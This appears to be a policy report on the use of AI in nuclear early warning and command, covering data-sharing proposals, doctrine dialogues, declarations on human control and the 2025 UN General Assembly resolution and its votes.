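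### Would Russia have believed the data?

Geoffrey Forden, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought the centre would fail even if it opened. In a paper for the Cato Institute, he called it "inherently ineffective" because Russian officers might not believe American data, especially when tensions were high. He wanted the United States to help Russia repair its own satellites. He pointed out that in three of four past false alerts, data from reliable satellites had shown leaders that no attack was under way when other systems indicated one.

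Steinbruner objected that the filtered reports would carry no margins of error, so Russian officers would struggle to compare them with their own measurements. If Russian radar put a launch 40 kilometres from the position on the American display, the officers could not tell whether this was a normal difference between two sensors, a mistake or a lie. Steinbruner expected the centre to do some good in ordinary times. In a confrontation, though, Russia would fear a surprise attack on its vulnerable forces and might need to act quickly, and he thought an exchange that had seemed successful until then could fail catastrophically.

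A partner could also falsify the data. If the United States planned an attack, it could hide the launch just by leaving its own missiles off the display, and the Russian officers would see the same empty screen as on a peaceful day. The American reports would therefore be least credible about American launches, the ones Russia most needed to know about.

On 10 May 2001, the fire that gives Bleek's article its title gutted a control centre near Moscow and cut contact with four warning satellites that watched American missile fields. Russian sources disagreed about whether full contact returned within a day or after four days. American warning data would have been especially useful to Russia during the outage, but Russian officers would also have been less able than usual to check it.

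One reply is that Russia could have checked the American data by comparing reports of Russian missile tests with its own records. Over several years, this would have shown how accurate the American system was. It would not have proved that the United States would report its own launches honestly in a war, but much of the centre's purpose was to prevent accidents in peacetime.

Another reply is to share data about other countries first. Russia and the United States would both gain from accurate reports of Iranian tests and would have less reason to deceive each other about them. Russian experts seemed to favour this approach. Forden thought joint centres could also help China, India and Pakistan if the data came from Russian and American sensors, because neither supplier would be a party to the conflict. But Steinbruner notes that detailed American data on an Iranian missile would also show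 Russia how well American satellites could track a Russian one.

Giving both sides control of the sensors could make deception harder. Under a proposal called RAMOS, the United States and Russia would have jointly developed and operated two infrared satellites that viewed each launch from different angles. Steinbruner wanted to go much further and eventually have both countries receive all the radar signals and infrared data at the same time. He accepted that the United States would then be unable to surprise Russia with a missile attack, and thought this was worth it. Few military planners would agree, so his scheme is the least likely of these proposals to be adopted, although it would provide the most reassurance. Under a more modest proposal published by the Carnegie Endowment, NATO and Russia would pool satellite and radar data, but each would still send its own data to its own command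 centres so that neither had to rely on the shared data alone.

### When AI interprets the data

Steinbruner also wanted the two countries to share the algorithms that turn sensor data into missile tracks. Otherwise, officers could look at identical data and reach different conclusions. For example, a satellite might record a bright flash at the edge of a cloud. One country's classifier, trained on its own test launches, might classify the flash as a rocket plume, while the other's classifies it as reflected sunlight. Exchanging the raw image would not settle the disagreement, because both sides already have it.

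In *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, Richter and Tom describe Chinese military-affiliated studies that use machine learning to combine measurements from several sensors into a single judgment on whether an object is a ballistic missile. Combining data can reduce the effect of a fault in one sensor, but it can also make it hard for operators to tell what each sensor detected, and so to check that two independent kinds of sensor agree. Richter and Tom rely largely on technical papers and say it is difficult to know what rules Chinese forces follow in practice.

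The 2000 reporting format would make this problem worse because it deliberately hid the source of the data. A report of "one intercontinental missile" could be based on matching satellite and radar detections, or on software that gave too much weight to one misleading infrared image. A better format would list a separate judgement for each type of sensor. A report might then state that infrared data indicated a launch, that this judgement came from a learned model, and that radar covering the area detected nothing. A rival could judge much better how seriously to take such a report, but the format would also expose gaps in radar coverage.

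Sharing the software itself is riskier than it was in 2001. Steinbruner thought that disclosing algorithms was more likely to improve them than to endanger anyone. That may be true of a rule-based tracking program, but an enemy with a copy of a learned classifier could try thousands of simulated decoys on it until one worked. If both countries adopted the same program, their systems would also probably make the same mistakes, and officers would mistake agreement between them for independent confirmation.

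Engineers in the two countries could run their own software on recordings of the same past events, such as announced space launches and known cases in which sunlight misled sensors, and compare the results while keeping the programs secret. A government could cheat by testing a better program than the one in service, but each side might still discover a kind of error it had not thought to look for.

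They would also need to agree on what the software's confidence figures mean. If an American model gives an 80% chance that an object is a missile, a Russian officer needs to know how often objects with that rating have turned out to be missiles. Data from routine launches would help to establish this, but only for peacetime.

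## Doctrine exchanges and expert dialogues between nuclear-armed states

Two countries could receive the same sensor data and respond differently, because each follows its own doctrine, the official account of when and how it would use its forces. Governments have occasionally explained their doctrines to rivals in person. The closest precedent for such an exchange about AI is a three-week seminar in Vienna in early 1990, where the military chiefs of Europe, the Soviet Union and North America met.

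### The Vienna seminar of 1990

The seminar ran from 16 January to 5 February, within wider talks among the 35 states of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe. The White House (1990) called it "unique in history", and it had few precedents. American and Soviet defence ministers had met in Washington for the first time only the previous October. They discussed strategy and budgets, but officials described the talks as broad rather than deep, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. and Soviet Defense Chiefs Meet at Pentagon for 1st Time*.

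General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke for the United States, and the Soviet chief of the general staff, Mikhail Moiseyev, also attended. Sládeček and Štěpánek (1992), in *Vojenská strategie*, a history of military strategy by two Czech reserve colonels, reprint parts of the Western speeches. Powell said that the United States had organised its defences to deter aggression, and described possible responses ranging from conventional to nuclear. General Maurice Schmitt said that France, as the weaker side, wanted an attacker to expect nuclear damage at home that would outweigh the value of defeating France. Britain's General Richard Vincent complained that the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, had far larger forces than it needed for defence.

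According to Nelson, in *Confidence and Security-Building Measures in Eastern Europe*, Warsaw Pact officers also objected throughout the seminar that some NATO doctrines were offensive, and the Poles pressed the point hardest. Their main example was Follow-on Forces Attack, a plan to strike an invading army's reinforcements before they reached the front. Powell said in his speech that NATO planned this because it was too heavily outnumbered to hold off successive waves of fresh armour. The Eastern officers knew how many tanks their own side had, so they could judge that claim themselves.

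Within the Pact, Hungary and Czechoslovakia were particularly active and joined the neutral and non-aligned states in asking for regular seminars. The first seminar had modest practical results. SIPRI's history of European confidence-building lists an exchange of information on military budgets and an agreement to review such measures every year. Eastern delegates also moved away from strategies of counterattack, but the seminar does not deserve credit for that. Communist governments had been falling for months, and on the seminar's third day Hungary demanded elsewhere in Vienna that Soviet troops leave its territory within two years (Stars and Stripes, 1990).

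The seminar also led to personal contacts. In October 1990 Moiseyev told President George H. W. Bush that he and Powell had met in Vienna and were now "like old friends", according to the White House's *Meeting with General Mikhail Moiseyev of the USSR* (1990). The remark may have been only politeness, but Moiseyev and Powell had signed a plan for exchanges between their armed forces the day before.

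Later in 1990 the participating states gave one another the right to ask about unusual military activities and receive an answer within 48 hours. States used the procedure three times during the Yugoslav crisis of 1991 and 1992, and it failed. SIPRI blames the lack of a clear definition of "unusual", a rule requiring consensus, and the lack of a peacekeeping force. A similar right to ask about AI in a warning system would need a clearer trigger, such as a public report that a state had installed a missile classifier based on machine learning. An answer within 48 hours would come too late to help during a false alarm, but it would be soon enough for questions about a new program.

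### Comparing doctrine with forces

The 1990 seminar was about conventional forces. Several speakers mentioned nuclear deterrence, but the agenda did not require anyone to explain how his country would decide whether a missile warning was real. The United States later declined a Soviet proposal for a seminar on naval doctrine. States are selective about which forces they will discuss, and nuclear command is likely to be among the last subjects they agree to.

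The participants met again in 1991, 1998 and 2001. In 1991 they agreed that offensive doctrines were undesirable but disagreed about what counted as defensive, and some of their terms were so incompatible that delegates proposed a list comparing them. At the 2001 seminar, the German political scientist Harald Müller explained what a state can learn from a rival's doctrine even if it is false (Müller 2001, *Multinational Security Cooperation and Military Doctrines in the OSCE Area*). In his view, a state that professes a defensive doctrine but deploys its forces for attack will appear deceptive. If it professes an aggressive doctrine without the forces to match, neighbours can see that it is bluffing and ask what it is afraid of.

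This test works only if outsiders can see the forces. In 1990 NATO could compare Soviet speeches with the number of Soviet troops leaving Hungary and Czechoslovakia, about 10,000 of whom had left by January. If a Chinese or American general told a seminar that their country's forces use no machine-learning model to help judge whether an attack is real, the audience would have no comparable evidence for checking the claim.

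Officers who would carry out a doctrine can also understand it differently from the officials who state it. Sládeček and Štěpánek describe a command exercise in Prague in 1961, at which the Soviet general Antonov asked Czechoslovak officers what they would do if two sources confirmed that the enemy would attack with nuclear weapons within twenty minutes. The officer playing a front commander checked that the sources were independent and decided to strike first. Antonov told him that this made him the aggressor, because their side had pledged not to use nuclear weapons first. The Soviet Union did not formally make that pledge until 1982, so Sládeček and Štěpánek may not have remembered his words exactly. They add that Soviet strategy later shifted from retaliating to pre-empting an enemy's nuclear strike.

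Official policy can differ greatly from what a duty officer would actually do, so exchanges about AI should include people who run warning centres. Ministers can state the policy that humans make the decisions, and duty officers could explain what happens when the software reports an attack and the radar shows nothing.

### The P5 process

The P5 have discussed nuclear doctrine in their own forum since 2010. Their senior nuclear officials meet informally and infrequently, and many experts consider the format inadequate, according to Arms Control Today's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). The forum's best-known product is a glossary of nuclear terms, published in 2015. Interpreters and diplomats can use it to check that two delegations mean the same thing by a term, but it contains no information about the states' forces.

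Officials from the five states met again in New York in the week of 5 October 2026. Several diplomats told Arms Control Today anonymously that the purpose was to understand one another's nuclear doctrines and postures better. None of the five governments had publicised or described the meeting by the time the magazine went to press.

Outsiders therefore cannot say whether AI came up. France, which chairs the process, had announced in April that it would urge the five to discuss strategic risks, the production of fissile material, the nuclear test ban and strategic stability. Strategic risks and strategic stability are broad enough topics to include AI, but the announcement did not mention it.

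Secrecy may have helped the officials speak frankly, but it also meant that the meeting could reassure only the people who attended and those they briefed. India and Pakistan, which are outside the P5, learned nothing from it, and neither did the legislators who fund the five states' command systems.

Governments can also disagree afterwards about what was proposed in private talks. On 6 October CNN reported that China had suggested reciprocal visits to Chinese and American nuclear weapons laboratories. Three days later senior Chinese officials denied the report to Arms Control Today. Between the report and the denial, Christopher Yeaw, an American assistant secretary of state, used a public event at the UN to repeat the charge that China had secretly conducted a nuclear test in 2020, in a presentation that diplomats described as confrontational. The Chinese officials who had met their P5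 counterparts that week then had to report the public accusation to their government along with any goodwill from the talks.

### American and Chinese officials

China and the United States last held a formal meeting on nuclear arms control in November 2023. China declined to hold another, and in July 2024 it ended the talks, citing American arms sales to Taiwan rather than anything the two delegations had said about nuclear weapons (Davenport, 2026, *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*).

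The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that the United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign-policy officials, and that the conversation drifted to politics and trade. This is an American account, and Chinese officials may well have thought that American restrictions on technology were part of the subject. Still, such talks need both people who can discuss how to test a model and people with the authority to say what their government will disclose.

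Six months later, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the Geneva talks did not become a regular series. At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) welcomes the decision. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the dialogue's purpose as keeping powerful models away from "nonstate actors".

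Nuclear weapons seem to have been a separate topic from AI at the summit. Trump said he had raised "denuclearization" with Xi and had received "a very positive response". The Chinese foreign minister's statement did not mention nuclear arms control. American officials later told the Wall Street Journal that they had been quietly talking to China about its growing arsenal and the alleged test. AI in nuclear command falls under both topics, so the officials responsible for each could leave it to the others.

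In September, when Xi was due in Washington for a state visit, the two governments added the AI incident channel and a planned memorandum on military communication in a crisis. Both are meant for emergencies, and neither would require a government to explain in peacetime what its warning software does.

American specialists disagree about how ambitious the AI dialogue should be. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that place some limits on both countries' AI. The analyst Paul Triolo suggests a crisis-management mechanism with agreed red lines on matters such as autonomous military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander think both ideas are premature. They propose that specialists from government agencies meet often to compare how they test models and reduce risks, with neither side making its safety work conditional on the other's. They think red lines might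 follow once the two sides have rebuilt some trust.

The advantage of this more modest plan for nuclear safety is that the specialists could discuss a problem without saying where it arises. For instance, Chinese and American engineers could compare ways of testing image classifiers without admitting that either country's missile-warning centres use them. But neither side would learn anything about the other's forces, so the dialogue might make both warning systems safer without making either government less suspicious.

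### The Shenzhen declaration of November 2026

On 19 November 2026 Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin held the first three-way summit of their countries' leaders, in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text of their four-point declaration. Three points cover reform of the United Nations, petroleum supplies and the International Criminal Court. The last repeats that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and announces that the three countries "will conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and preventing proliferation.

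The declaration does not mention AI or command systems. It also does not specify the dialogue's date, participants, level, or first topic. Britain and France, the other members of the P5, are not included.

The day before the summit, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026) suggested that a productive meeting might achieve outcomes including a three-way commitment to human control over nuclear use, a senior-level channel on AI and nuclear risk, regular fail-safe reviews, and talks on a US–China agreement to announce missile tests. The declaration includes none of these. The organisation had also advised modest expectations, and wrote that a commitment by the leaders with clear directives to begin dialogues would be significant. The declaration contains such a commitment but no directives.

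The statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" offers only limited reassurance. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first endorsed it in 1985, and the P5 repeated it in January 2022, shortly before Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine and began making nuclear threats.

A possible change in China's position may be more important. China has traditionally refused arms control with the United States and Russia until they make deep cuts in their arsenals. Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's published remarks omitted this condition. That is weak evidence of a new policy, especially since Trump told Fox News the same morning that the Chinese had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons in return for a halt to their build-up. But a dialogue on risks does not require agreement on numbers, so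 if China will hold one without conditions, the countries could discuss how each guards against false warnings while China's arsenal is still growing.

### Two unofficial dialogues

Experts from nuclear-armed states have already discussed AI and nuclear weapons in Track II talks, in which participants do not speak for their governments. They can therefore try out ideas that an official could not mention without appearing to make an offer.

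The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua CISS have brought together American and Chinese specialists on AI in national security since October 2019. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* explains that the two teams decided to write parallel glossaries, one American and one Chinese, because each needed to know exactly what the other meant by its terms. For AI, this may be more useful than a joint glossary like the P5's. Negotiators who need a single definition tend to settle on a vague one, whereas two definitions side by side would show, for example, if only one country counted rule-based missile tracking as AI.

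In Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the teams also promised to support both governments as an official dialogue took shape. In September 2026, Brookings published *Advancing human control of military AI*, in which two authors give an American and a Chinese perspective on acceptable uses of AI in national security.

Governments have taken some steps that Brookings writers had recommended. Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*, published in January 2024, proposed human control over nuclear decisions as an early goal and sharing information about AI incidents as a less controversial one. Biden and Xi affirmed human control that November, and the incident channel of September 2026 resembles the information-sharing proposal. It is harder to show that the recommendations caused these decisions, because both ideas were widely discussed and officials could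 have reached them on their own. At the least, the experts had prepared proposals that leaders could adopt quickly once they wanted something to announce.

The second dialogue brought together experts from all the P5 countries between January 2022 and December 2024. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy and the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, organised it as the Normandy P5 Initiative. The discussions began with catastrophic risks in general and gradually narrowed to AI in nuclear command. The participants, who included political leaders, military officials, AI specialists and scholars, held four roundtables in person and several conferences online. The organisers also consulted the five countries' disarmament ambassadors.

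The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025), written with the Strategic Foresight Group, proposes that the P5 add AI to their nuclear glossary and publish doctrines that cover AI in nuclear command. It also proposes that technical officials meet periodically and senior military leaders every two years. It recommends that the launch command have no network connection to early-warning or decision-support software, and that any system that detects threats by calculating probabilities have a second source for comparison. It also recommends that states research back-up algorithms that do the same job but are trained on different data.

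The framework describes demanding any transparency about algorithms as perhaps "utopian" and leaves that goal to "a distant future". In the meantime, it proposes promoting explainability, meaning that a state's own operators can understand why a program reached its conclusion. This would make the state's system safer without revealing anything to a rival. Other obstacles the framework identifies are that none of the P5 countries is clear internally about how it might integrate AI into nuclear command, and that a government investing heavily in AI may deny the risks to calm its public.

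The framework is weaker evidence of what governments would accept than its list of participants suggests. The two organisations that wrote it do not attribute any proposal to the Chinese, Russian or other national experts, so readers cannot tell which ideas had support from experts of different countries. In February 2025 the organisations also wrote that the official P5 process did not cover the connection between AI and nuclear weapons, even though their project had been consulting P5 ambassadors for three years.

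### Who attends, and who can walk out

Simple preparation could have improved the Geneva talks of 2024. The two governments could exchange lists of participants and agree that each side will send at least one official authorised to disclose information, one engineer who tests software and one officer with experience of a warning centre. MacCarthy and Schonander also recommend pairing senior officials with technical experts, and mention a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, one of its most senior politicians, to the new AI dialogue. A politician of his rank could commit China to further meetings, but would probably not know how Chinese engineers check a classifier.

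Suspensions are harder to prevent because governments use them deliberately. China ended the nuclear talks to punish the United States over Taiwan. The United States broke off its strategic stability dialogue with Russia, which had met three times under Biden, after the invasion of Ukraine. In both cases, the governments lost contact as relations worsened and the risk of misjudgement rose, when they had the most reason to talk.

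The new AI dialogue faces the same risk. In May 2026 Trump was holding back a $12 billion to $14 billion arms sale to Taiwan, which he called "a very good negotiating chip". If he approves the sale, China could respond by cancelling the next round of talks, as it did in 2024.

A larger group may be more durable than a two-way dialogue, because the other members can still meet if one government boycotts. The P5 members were still meeting in October 2026, despite the war in Ukraine and the dispute over nuclear testing. However, the P5 process may also have survived because it requires so little of its members. Discussing where each country uses AI in nuclear command would be a harder test.

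Routine also helps keep exchanges going. American and Russian duty officers kept exchanging launch notices after their governments had stopped talking about strategy, partly because they did not need a minister's approval for each message. Technical meetings on AI could work similarly, with dates set years ahead and engineers authorised in advance to discuss a fixed list of subjects. A leader could still cancel the meetings, but would have to order it, whereas talks that need new approval each time can lapse through neglect.

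A seminar on AI like the one held in 1990 would reveal most if participants could question one another. A government can easily write a speech that fits a false claim, but it would have more trouble getting a general, a warning officer and an engineer to give consistent answers for three weeks, especially if rivals could question them separately and return to the same point days later. Rivals might ask who can disconnect the software, how often officers have overruled it in exercises, and whether a machine-learning model affects the confidence level that reaches the head of state. A government with a secret automated system would be more reluctant to send people who could answer, or would send only officials who knew nothing about the system and whose answers could be sincere but wrong.

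## What nuclear-armed states have declared about human control

Governments have said much less in public than such questioning might reveal. Most of their declarations about AI in nuclear command are one sentence long, and small differences in wording matter a great deal.

France, the United Kingdom and the United States issued the broadest declaration in 2022, for a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A French diplomat repeated it on behalf of all three in October 2025. According to France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), the three states have committed to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on the use of nuclear weapons.

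Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on a narrower statement when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. Renshaw and Hunnicutt reported in *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* that, according to the White House, the two leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human ...". This wording is also a little weaker than a commitment because it only affirms a need.

### What each wording covers

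The difference becomes clearer when the two sentences are applied to the steps between a warning and a launch.

| Task a machine might perform | Does the 2022 formula require human control? | Does the 2024 statement? |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a heat signal is a missile | Yes, if the task is "critical" | No |
| Putting bombers on alert | Probably not | No |
| Ranking strike options for the leader | Yes, if the task is "critical" | No |
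| Deciding to use nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes |
| Sending the launch order | Yes | No |

Two of the answers depend on the word "critical", which the three governments did not define. Suppose a learned classifier examines infrared signals, and ground radar then checks its findings. A defence ministry could call the classifier critical because it starts the rest of the process, or not critical because the radar should catch its mistakes. "Involvement" is also vague because it could mean only confirming the outcome of a step, whereas control means being able to change it.

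"Executing" also cannot be meant fully literally, because a missile guides itself after launch and nobody can recall it. The three governments presumably mean that human control lasts until the moment of launch, but they have not said so.

Alerts are a more serious gap. In June 1980 American bomber crews started their engines because of a false display, although nobody had decided to use a weapon. Software could arguably order such an alert by itself without violating either sentence. A rival would see only the bombers and might think a leader was deliberately preparing for war.

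The 2024 statement also does not specify when a person must decide. In peacetime, a leader could order a machine to retaliate if certain conditions were later met, and then claim that a human had made the decision. That claim would be harder to defend under the 2022 wording, because the machine would be executing the decision without anyone's involvement.

The wider wording matters because it covers the tasks governments seem most interested in giving to AI. In *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, Saltini (2023) found that all of the P5 saw value in AI for situational awareness, early detection of threats and decision support. The 2024 statement leaves these tasks out because they inform a decision. The finding draws on reviews of the Chinese, French, Russian and British literature and on two workshops, so it is better evidence of what specialists in those countries think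 than of what their armed forces have installed.

### Where governments kept the wider wording

The United States tried to get other states to adopt the 2022 formula. Its February 2023 political declaration on the military use of AI called on all states to maintain human control over the same nuclear actions. The revised version it published for other governments to endorse that November left out the nuclear sentence, so they could sign without making any commitment on nuclear command.

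A summit on military AI in Seoul in September 2024 produced a "blueprint for action" that, according to Reuters, stressed human control and involvement in the use of nuclear weapons. About 60 governments endorsed the blueprint, but China did not. Two months later, Xi agreed with Biden on a narrower sentence about human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is only weak evidence that Beijing will accept human control over the decision but not over the steps around it, because China may have had other objections to the blueprint.

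The United States kept its broader position after the Lima statement, which went only as far as Washington and Beijing could agree. The Trump administration joined the French statement of October 2025, and an American delegate referred other governments to it a few days later, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). The United States has therefore reaffirmed the 2022 formula under a president who did not make the original commitment.

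Trump has not secured a similar sentence from Russia, even in the Shenzhen declaration of November 2026.

### Russia and India

All of the P5 except Russia had made political statements on human control by early 2025, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Saltini's finding that all five emphasise human oversight is consistent with this, because her study also drew on what experts had written and said.

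Russia gave its fullest public explanation in October 2025, when its delegate opposed a UN resolution on the subject. He called the initiative premature and argued that separating AI in nuclear forces from the rest of strategic stability was counterproductive. He also argued that nuclear-armed states should be the main ones to discuss it. According to the UN transcript of the debate, he pointed out that states share no definition of AI or human control, and said that any commitments would therefore be speculative and open to varied interpretations.

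He was right about the definitions, since the 2022 formula does not explain some of its terms. But this is a better argument against a joint declaration than against a national one, because Russia could define the terms itself and then say what its own machines are allowed to do.

The Russian delegate neither affirmed nor denied that people control Russia's nuclear weapons. Russia's published nuclear doctrine reserves the decision to use them for the president. In substance that comes close to what Biden and Xi affirmed, although the doctrine is about who has authority and does not mention AI. Moscow may therefore object less to the principle than to discussing it with states that have no nuclear weapons.

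India went further than Russia in the same debate, although it did not support the resolution either. Its delegate said India's position was that "decisions to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans", which covers about as much as the Lima statement. India is not one of the P5, and it made the commitment without requiring anything in return from other governments.

### General Assembly resolution 80/23

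Mexico proposed the resolution, with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta as its first co-sponsors. The General Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025. It is not legally binding (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*).

In the first paragraph of *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, whether or not they contain AI. This is broader than either earlier formula because it covers whole systems, not just selected actions or the final decision.

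In the second paragraph, the Assembly urges nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to publish policies "affirming and operationalizing" the principles that command systems containing AI will remain under human control and oversight and that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

To operationalise a principle, a government would have to turn it into procedures, for instance by specifying which officer must approve a warning and what evidence that officer must see. A rival would learn much more from these procedures than from a statement of the principle. The ban on initiating decisions could also have practical consequences. In the American system, duty officers open the conference that may eventually include the president. If software opened that conference by itself, a machine would arguably be initiating a decision, even though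 the president would still make it.

The Assembly asked for little beyond published policies. It asked states to inform "relevant forums" of their measures voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security", so a government could withhold almost anything and still claim to have complied. The request for published policies was addressed to "nuclear-weapon States", which in UN documents usually means the P5, so India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan could argue that it did not apply to them.

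The preamble to the General Assembly's resolution attributed the 2022 formula only to France and Britain. It mentioned the United States only with China, as a party to the Lima statement. Anyone who relied on the resolution would therefore underestimate what the United States had promised.

### How the nuclear-armed states voted

None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for the resolution, which was adopted by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States among the nine opponents. The others were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to Mennesson and Harjani.

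An earlier vote in the Assembly's disarmament committee is more revealing, because delegates also voted separately on two paragraphs. One warned that malfunctions, intrusions and misleading outputs in AI systems could lead to accidental nuclear use. The other put the subject on the Assembly's 2026 agenda. The United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) records how each state voted on 31 October 2025.

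| State | AI's technical faults | Discussing it again in 2026 | Whole resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| France | Against | Against | Against |
| India | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| Israel | Against | Against | Against |
| North Korea | Abstained | Abstained | Against |
| Pakistan | For | Abstained | Abstained |
| Russia | Against | Against | Against |
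| United Kingdom | Against | Against | Against |
| United States | Against | Against | Against |

Pakistan was the only nuclear-armed state to support either paragraph. None of the nine voted to discuss the subject again. The committee held no separate vote on the demand for human control, so the record does not show whether any government objected to the demand itself.

France, Britain and the United States said that they opposed the resolution because it did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. The objection has some merit, since the preamble mentions benefits for verifying disarmament and reducing risk but none for warning or command. However, Australia, Switzerland and Japan had the same complaint, and Australia and Switzerland voted in favour while Japan abstained. The complaint can therefore hardly have been the only reason for voting against.

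Mennesson and Harjani suggest another motive, which is that the nuclear-weapon states wanted to stop even a non-binding resolution from creating expectations about how they should behave. The vote on the 2026 agenda supports this view, since a government that only wanted better wording would have had some reason to return to the subject and negotiate.

In 2025 the United States also seems to have objected to the UN's role in governing AI, whatever a resolution's subject. On the same day as that vote, the Assembly adopted a broader resolution on military AI, which the United States opposed but France and Britain did not. The United States had voted for a similar text in 2024. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the American delegation now feared a first step towards centralised global control of the technology.

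The abstaining states gave other reasons. India said that AI in nuclear command needed more discussion, that some concepts lacked a common meaning, and that AI might improve command systems. According to Mennesson and Harjani, Pakistan complained that the resolution ignored risks outside command systems and differences in how states manage those systems and what they disclose. They describe China's reasoning as similar to that of the other nuclear-weapon states. North Korea and Israel explained several of their other votes in the committee, but neither explained this one in the transcripts of the sessions before and after the vote.

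Mexico had already made concessions. It assured delegates that the resolution created no new mechanism or process and would not affect the UN budget. Egypt, which voted in favour, regretted that the text had become much less ambitious and that the nuclear-weapon states still did not support it. The softer wording may have won over some governments without nuclear weapons, such as Switzerland, whose delegate praised the changes, but it won no votes from nuclear-armed states.

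Mennesson and Harjani nonetheless see the resolution as a platform for continuing dialogue. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), a commentary from an Indian think tank, is more reserved, calling it a cautious move limited by rivalry and uneven commitments. ORF's view fits the votes better. The Assembly can put the subject on its agenda, as it did for the session that opened in September 2026, but it cannot make a nuclear-armed government answer questions.

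The Assembly also asked treaty meetings and other disarmament bodies to develop common understandings and confidence-building measures on human control. The obvious place to start was the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, since all the P5 are parties to the treaty. The treaty's members failed to agree on a final document there, so they still have no common wording on AI in nuclear command.

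### Holding a government to its words

A public declaration lets others object when a state's conduct contradicts it, and a broader declaration covers more conduct. If a leaked contract showed that American software could send a launch order with nobody involved, allies, members of Congress and Chinese diplomats could all point out that this contradicted the 2022 US declaration. If a similar contract leaked in China, the Chinese government could reply that it had promised only that a person would make the decision.

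Officials can also cite a declaration inside their own government. An officer who objected to the design of a new warning program could argue that the design broke a public commitment, which carries more weight than a personal opinion. The Federation of American Scientists wants the US government to make such objections easier by writing human control into technical requirements, training and operational doctrine.

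Without such requirements, very different practices can fit the same declaration. In March 2026, the commander of STRATCOM said that AI was integral to its mission. That is consistent with the 2022 wording, because people might control every critical step. But his statement does not show that they do, and rivals cannot inspect the systems to find out.

Even a sincere government may overestimate how much control its officers have. Participants in the federation's 2025 workshop cited research in which people followed a machine's instructions despite visible reasons not to. They also worried that officers who relied on AI would lose the skills needed to challenge it. An officer with thirty seconds to approve a classifier's judgement and no other sensor to consult is involved in the decision, but may have no real basis for disagreeing.

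Stanislav Petrov had reason to doubt the warning in 1983, but he still had to break protocol to report it as a false alarm. A government could require an officer in the same position to pass on whatever the screen showed, and still truthfully declare that a human was involved.

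## Which command functions a state should declare human-only

A government could make its promise of human control harder to keep in name only by listing the tasks that no machine will perform. American doctrine divides nuclear command into five functions, which Shanahan lists as managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making decisions and directing the forces. These functions are too broad to reserve entirely for humans. Monitoring, for example, includes both collecting data about foreign forces and assessing what the data mean, and nobody proposes making the collection of satellite data human-only. The table divides nuclear command into ten smaller tasks.

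| Function | Case for reserving it to people | Case for machine help | How sharply a declaration could define it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | An officer may recognise a sensor fault | People cannot watch for rocket plumes from orbit | Poorly, since machines already do it |
| Attack assessment | People can ask why anyone would attack now | Software does not tire and may reject a false track sooner | Fairly well, if it names the officers and the evidence they must see |
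| Fusing of sources | A merged picture can hide a disagreement between sensors | Software can compare many feeds in seconds | Poorly, since all display software combines data |
| Option generation | The list of options shapes the choice | Planners could compare more options, including smaller ones | Poorly, since a person may sign what software drafted |
| Targeting | A wrong target may kill people the leader meant to spare | Software can find mobile launchers and correct old data | Fairly well for approving targets, poorly for finding them |
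| Authorisation | A person should answer for a decision to kill millions | A machine could respond after the leaders had died | Sharply, if it names the person |
| Authentication | An officer may notice that a caller sounds coerced or fake | Machines compare codes quickly and accurately | Sharply |
| Transmission | A software fault could send an order nobody gave | Machines can route a message around damaged links | Sharply for releasing an order, poorly for relaying it |
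| Execution | Crews can question an order or refuse it | A launch needs fewer people and less time | Sharply, up to the moment of launch |
| Recall | An enemy could fake a recall to disarm the state | Software might stop a mistaken launch sooner | Sharply for bombers; nobody can recall a missile |

A declaration could most precisely define the tasks at the end of the chain from warning to launch, where governments have the least interest in using AI. Machine learning is most useful near the beginning, where it is hard to separate the machine's work from people's. A state could therefore publish a precise list of human-only functions without giving up any use of AI it wanted.

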